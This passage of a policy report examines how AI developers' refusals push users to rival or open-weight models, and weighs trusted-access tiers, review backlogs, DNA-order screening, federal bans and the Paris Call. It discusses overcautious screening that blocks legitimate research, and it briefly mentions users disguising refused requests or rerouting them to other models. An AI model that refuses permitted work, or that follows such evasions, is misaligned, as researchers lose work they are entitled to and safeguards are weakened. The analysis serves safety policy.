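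George's argument is better than "someone else will do it", because he claims that his replacement would do more harm. A developer could similarly argue that it should accept some dangerous requests so that it can watch the users and stop them later, which it couldn't do if they ran a private copy of an open-weight model. How much harm this would prevent depends on how many of those projects the developer would later stop. Anthropic's failure to keep out the platform behind the chikungunya research gives some reason to doubt that it would stop many.

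## What makes displacement more or less likely

Whether people take stopped work elsewhere depends mainly on six conditions.

| Condition | Displacement is more likely when | Displacement is less likely when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of substitutes | Another model does the task about as well | Only the strict developer's newest model can do it |
| Cost of switching | The user changes a line of code or already has a fallback model | The user must buy hardware, move data and retrain staff |
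| Share of harmless work stopped | The screen blocks most of a field | The screen blocks an occasional request |
| Length of review | Decisions take weeks | Decisions take hours or a few days |
| Need for scarce computing | The project runs on a few rented chips | The project needs thousands of chips |
| Rules at other developers | Rivals accept what the screen refuses | Rivals refuse the same requests |

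These conditions interact. Suppose a screen holds back a project worth $10,000 to a researcher. Another model would do the job 80 percent as well and cost $500 to set up, so switching is worth $7,500. If the developer approves 90 percent of such projects, and each week of delay costs 5 percent of the project's original value, waiting is worth an average of $9,000 minus $450 for each week of review. The researcher should switch if the review will take more than about three weeks. If the other model did the job only half as well as the original, the researcher should wait up to ten weeks. But if the developer approved only half of such projects, a researcher with the 80 percent substitute should switch at once.

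Many researchers can start work on another model during the review. That makes a quick decision more valuable than the example suggests, since someone who has already set up a replacement has less reason to come back.

Most of the evidence on how to reduce displacement comes from developers' rules for access to their models, and the evidence on papers comes from biology. Nobody appears to have measured displacement before and after any of the steps below.

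### Trusted access

If vetted users get looser safeguards, the screen stops less harmless work, which makes *W* in the break-even formula smaller. Vetted researchers also have a reason to stay if the developer's model is better than anything they could switch to.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered security professionals three levels of access since October. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has a Blue and a Red tier.

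| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Newest general model with looser safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
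| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.1 Sol if the organisation also has Red |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra |

An independent researcher who finds software flaws for a living can therefore get looser safeguards on Anthropic's strongest security model, but not on OpenAI's newest models. If such a researcher switches from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, the work moves to a developer that checks identities and monitors use, so this kind of displacement probably adds little risk.

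Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 for biology through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, for purposes such as vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. These organisations must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own application, which is open to organisations with business contracts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a special plan, but a university laboratory in Brazil would need a business contract.

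Waiting times are short for basic security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But even two days is too long during a break-in, so security teams need to apply before one happens. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had turned to an open-weight model.

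Some users still object to the vetting. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on their customers, and objects that the programme rejects commands that differ from normal activity. Security research often looks abnormal, so this is a real weakness. Anthropic said in an earlier version of the programme's rules that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

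The programmes are least useful to several of the groups most likely to leave. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered as a business for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept security vendors' applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, and OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing work, although it has a separate partner programme. Many of the companies now building automatic fallbacks to open-weight models sell such products.

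Privacy is another obstacle, because Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It plans to let customers store this data on infrastructure they control, which might bring back some who left over privacy. For researchers who care most about price, Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project.

Verifying users' identities can also make other restrictions less disruptive. Anthropic's June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected Americans too because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A developer that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving the Americans.

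Vetting can fail because it is easier to check who someone is than what they intend. The scientists in Anthropic's chikungunya case, for example, were affiliated with real institutions. Someone can also steal an approved user's account. Anthropic therefore requires more secure logins and, for the two higher tiers, background checks.

A rough calculation shows how many mistakes are acceptable in a vetting programme. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply and 10 of them plan dangerous projects. Vetting rejects eight of those ten and approves 95 percent of the harmless applicants, or about 9,490 people. As in the earlier example of direct risk, each dangerous project causes 10 units of harm if the developer helps with it. If the developer refuses, the project has a 30 percent chance of moving to a place where it causes 20 units, so the expected harm is 6 units. Each of the two mistaken approvals therefore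 adds 4 units of expected harm, for a total of 8.

If 80 percent of the approved harmless researchers would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the programme keeps about 7,600 of them. It reduces total risk if each of these researchers would have added more than about 0.001 units of harm by strengthening a less careful developer. That threshold is low, even without counting the value of their research. But if the two dangerous researchers were planning something 100 times as harmful, the threshold would rise to about 0.1 units. This is a good reason to vet more strictly for work on viruses than for work on ordinary software flaws.

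### Better review

More precise screening reduces displacement without giving anyone special access. Anthropic says it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its new rules before it cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in August 2026. Newer results suggest that screening now barely reduces performance in most scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average could still hide large losses in a field such as virology.

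When people review the flags, sorting them by difficulty can shorten most waits. In the earlier example, two experts with 320 hours a month faced 209 flags that took an average of two hours each, and the backlog grew by 49 a month. Suppose 125 of those flags take ten minutes, 63 take two hours and 21 take 13 hours, for almost the same total hours. If the experts start with the easy and medium cases, they finish all 188 in about 147 hours and have time for 13 of the hard ones, so only about eight a month join the backlog. Nine in ten researchers get an answer within the month, without any extra staff. But the hard cases wait longer, and they include the professional research in sensitive fields that is most important to get right.

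A deadline can keep hard cases from waiting indefinitely, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. Automatic release is reasonable for results that a first check has rated low-risk. Overdue high-risk results could go to a senior reviewer with the power to decide. Automatically refusing overdue results gives people more reason to leave.

Appeals let researchers get mistaken refusals corrected without switching developers. Anthropic lets applicants rejected from its security programme reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. A proper appeal would go to someone who did not make the original decision. Successful appeals also supply labelled examples of false positives, which a developer can use to retrain its classifier. But dangerous users can appeal too, and they would learn from detailed reasons for a refusal how to disguise the next request.

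Reviewers also need shared criteria. In the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and called for agreed categories of dangerous information. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily, which may be because he had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because Diggans's reviewers were judging a way to evade DNA screening, while Sofroniew's were judging a protein model.

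Removing the dangerous part of a paper lets its authors publish the rest and get credit for it, so they have less reason to post the full paper on their own website. The Twist Bioscience and Microsoft project is a useful model. When the full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the team withheld sensitive data and code and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit that decides which researchers may see them. Other scientists can still check the work, which they could not do if the team had deleted the material.

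Readers of an edited paper still learn that a result exists and roughly where to look, and in one test cheap models found most of the software flaws when told which files to search. Editing can also remove something that legitimate users need. Sofroniew acknowledged that leaving viral sequences out of ESM-3's training data made the model worse at predicting viral fitness, which makes it less useful to scientists who study viruses or design vaccines. Those scientists might look for a model trained on such sequences.

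Research can also be reviewed before it begins, when stopping it wastes less work. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, encourages funders to examine biological risks before awarding grants. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which leads the compact, said such reviews can catch problems early, especially outside the United States. In automated research, where a project may take two days, the equivalent is to check the research goal.

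### DNA orders and shared standards

A developer loses fewer users to its rivals if they refuse the same requests. Companies that make DNA to order have tried to agree on common checks, and their experience is the closest precedent. A company that screens orders on its own risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

More than 40 companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Diggans said companies check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous sequences and natural biological products. The project with Microsoft found that AI-altered proteins can get past the sequence comparison, so Twist Bioscience and Microsoft adapted cybersecurity methods to close the gaps. A common standard lets companies share this work, which a small company could hardly afford to do alone.

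Screening costs money for software and expert staff, and it slows some orders down. Suppose a company makes a profit of $30 on a typical order and spends $200 on each manual review. If it reviews one order in 20, reviews cost an average of $10 per order, a third of its profit. A rival that doesn't screen could charge less and ship faster. Orders have also become larger and faster to fill, so a review that takes days is now more noticeable. Yassif expects tiered access to biological AI tools to be expensive too. She said academic researchers and small start-ups could not pay for it themselves and governments would need to help.

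The consortium cannot compel sellers to join. Suppose 19 of 20 sellers screen their orders. A customer who is refused by one and doesn't know which seller is lax will probably face the same check at the next, but a determined customer only needs to find the one that doesn't screen. Wide membership therefore prevents much of the casual displacement but can fail to stop the most dangerous customers, unless the seller that doesn't screen is hard to find or can't make the sequence.

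The American government's guidance and the consortium's protocol were both voluntary at the time of the workshop. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded laboratories to buy only from sellers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. In September 2026, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protections.

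The same executive order led to a new policy on high-risk biology in July 2026. Under that policy, every institution with federal life-sciences funding must set up a review committee of five experts by January 2027, according to Granted's *Every Institution With Federal Life Sciences Funding Must Stand Up a New* (2026). Rules tied to public money may not cover laboratories that don't take any, just as Bush's limits on stem cell research did not apply to privately funded work.

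Each piece of DNA requires a new order, which the seller can refuse, but AI developers can't refuse further use of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. Shared standards among AI developers can therefore reduce movement between hosted models but will do little about downloaded copies. In biology, DNA screening partly makes up for this weakness. A plan from an unscreened model is less dangerous if nobody will make the DNA for it, so better DNA screening lowers the harm at the destination, *rₐ*, whichever model the person used.

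Mehta suggests a way to extend common standards across countries, modelled on international banking rules. A committee with no enforcement power writes those rules, and each country's supervisor applies them and recognises the work of the others. For AI, developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures in a standard format to a national coordinator, which would look for patterns across laboratories. The coordinator could notice when a group that one developer had banned turned up at another.

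The proposal covers only the systems that developers use internally, and would begin as a voluntary pilot. It also spares small developers and open-source projects from heavy requirements. That sensibly keeps costs down, but it would leave lightly regulated places for displaced work to go. If countries recognise one another's supervision, a company can choose the most lenient supervisor unless someone checks that every supervisor applies the standard properly.

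### Banning Chinese models from federal work

Governments can also try to restrict the use of models from the developers and countries where the work would move. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed keeping Chinese AI models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They see American companies' growing use of these models as a security risk and warn that replacing them later would take years. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

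Such a ban would raise the cost of switching for federal contractors, who could lose government business if they used a model such as Kimi K3. It would not affect a student, a foreign laboratory or a company with no federal work. It would also be hard to enforce, because a contractor can run a downloaded model on its own machines without anyone outside noticing. The Chinese developer earns nothing directly from such a copy, so a ban would also take little revenue from it.

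The larger problem is that a private copy of an American open-weight model is as hard to monitor as a copy of a Chinese one. If the US government helped produce better American open models, people refused by Claude would have better substitutes with equally weak controls. The proposal makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on China, which was the two chairs' concern.

A ban could also hurt defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June opposing the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the same reason, according to Axios. A federal contractor in Hugging Face's position would face a similar problem if hosted models refused its requests and the law barred the Chinese alternative. The government could reduce this danger by making sure contractors get trusted access before any ban takes effect.

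### The Paris Call

An international agreement could make the rules more similar everywhere, but the most recent attempt is weak. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

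The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. A user whom OpenAI refuses can therefore turn to Google's models or to an open-weight model from China. The agreement also doesn't require the developers that signed it to refuse the same requests.

The shared alerts are the most promising part. When Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya research, for example, other developers could have learned from an alert what to look for. This would work only if companies treated such a ban as a serious incident, and if the developer the work moved to had joined the agreement and kept control of its model.

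### What a developer should record

Developers already know how many requests they refuse. To estimate displacement, they also need to record what happens after a refusal and track dangerous and harmless requests separately.

| What to record | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned requests | The user gave up or went elsewhere | The user had lost interest or was only testing the model |
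| Resubmissions | The user made the work safer or disguised it | The user fixed an unclear question |
| Users who leave after a refusal | The work moved to another developer | A cheaper or better model came out |
| Similar results elsewhere | The authors moved the work, or others rediscovered it | Many teams were working on the same question |

Some users who leave after a refusal would have left anyway, so the developer needs to compare refused users with similar users who were not refused. It can use its own classifier to find them. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.80. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the classifier blocks only the second. If 30 percent of users just above the threshold have stopped bringing that kind of work three months later, compared with 20 percent just below it, the refusal probably caused the 10-point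 difference.

By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 290 users on each side of the line to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, and about 3,800 on each side to distinguish 3 percent from 2 percent. A large developer has enough users for either test in common subjects, though perhaps not in virology. The method covers only borderline requests, so it misses people whose clearly dangerous requests score far above the line and who may be more determined to find another model.

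Users who stay with a developer can also displace work, since many now send only their refused prompts to another model. The developer can look for users who return with the results of a step its model refused. For instance, if Claude refuses to design an experiment and the same user later asks it to edit a report on that experiment, the user evidently got the design elsewhere. The design may have come from a colleague, so the later request is evidence that the work continued, but not that another model did it.

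Services such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway could measure switching better because they route prompts to many developers' models. They could count how often a customer sends a refused prompt to another model within an hour, and publish totals by subject without revealing any prompts. These would be the most direct figures available on displacement between models, although they would miss people who switch to a private copy of a model.

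The developer can keep a dated private summary of each withheld result and search regularly for similar work. If the same authors publish the result elsewhere, it counts as displacement, while publication by an unrelated team counts as rediscovery. The dates of rediscoveries let the developer estimate how much delay it gains by withholding. For example, if it withholds 40 results and unrelated teams publish six of them within a year, the constant-rate model gives a half-life of about 4.3 years. The summaries need strong protection, because anyone who stole them would learn which dangerous ideas work, even without the papers.
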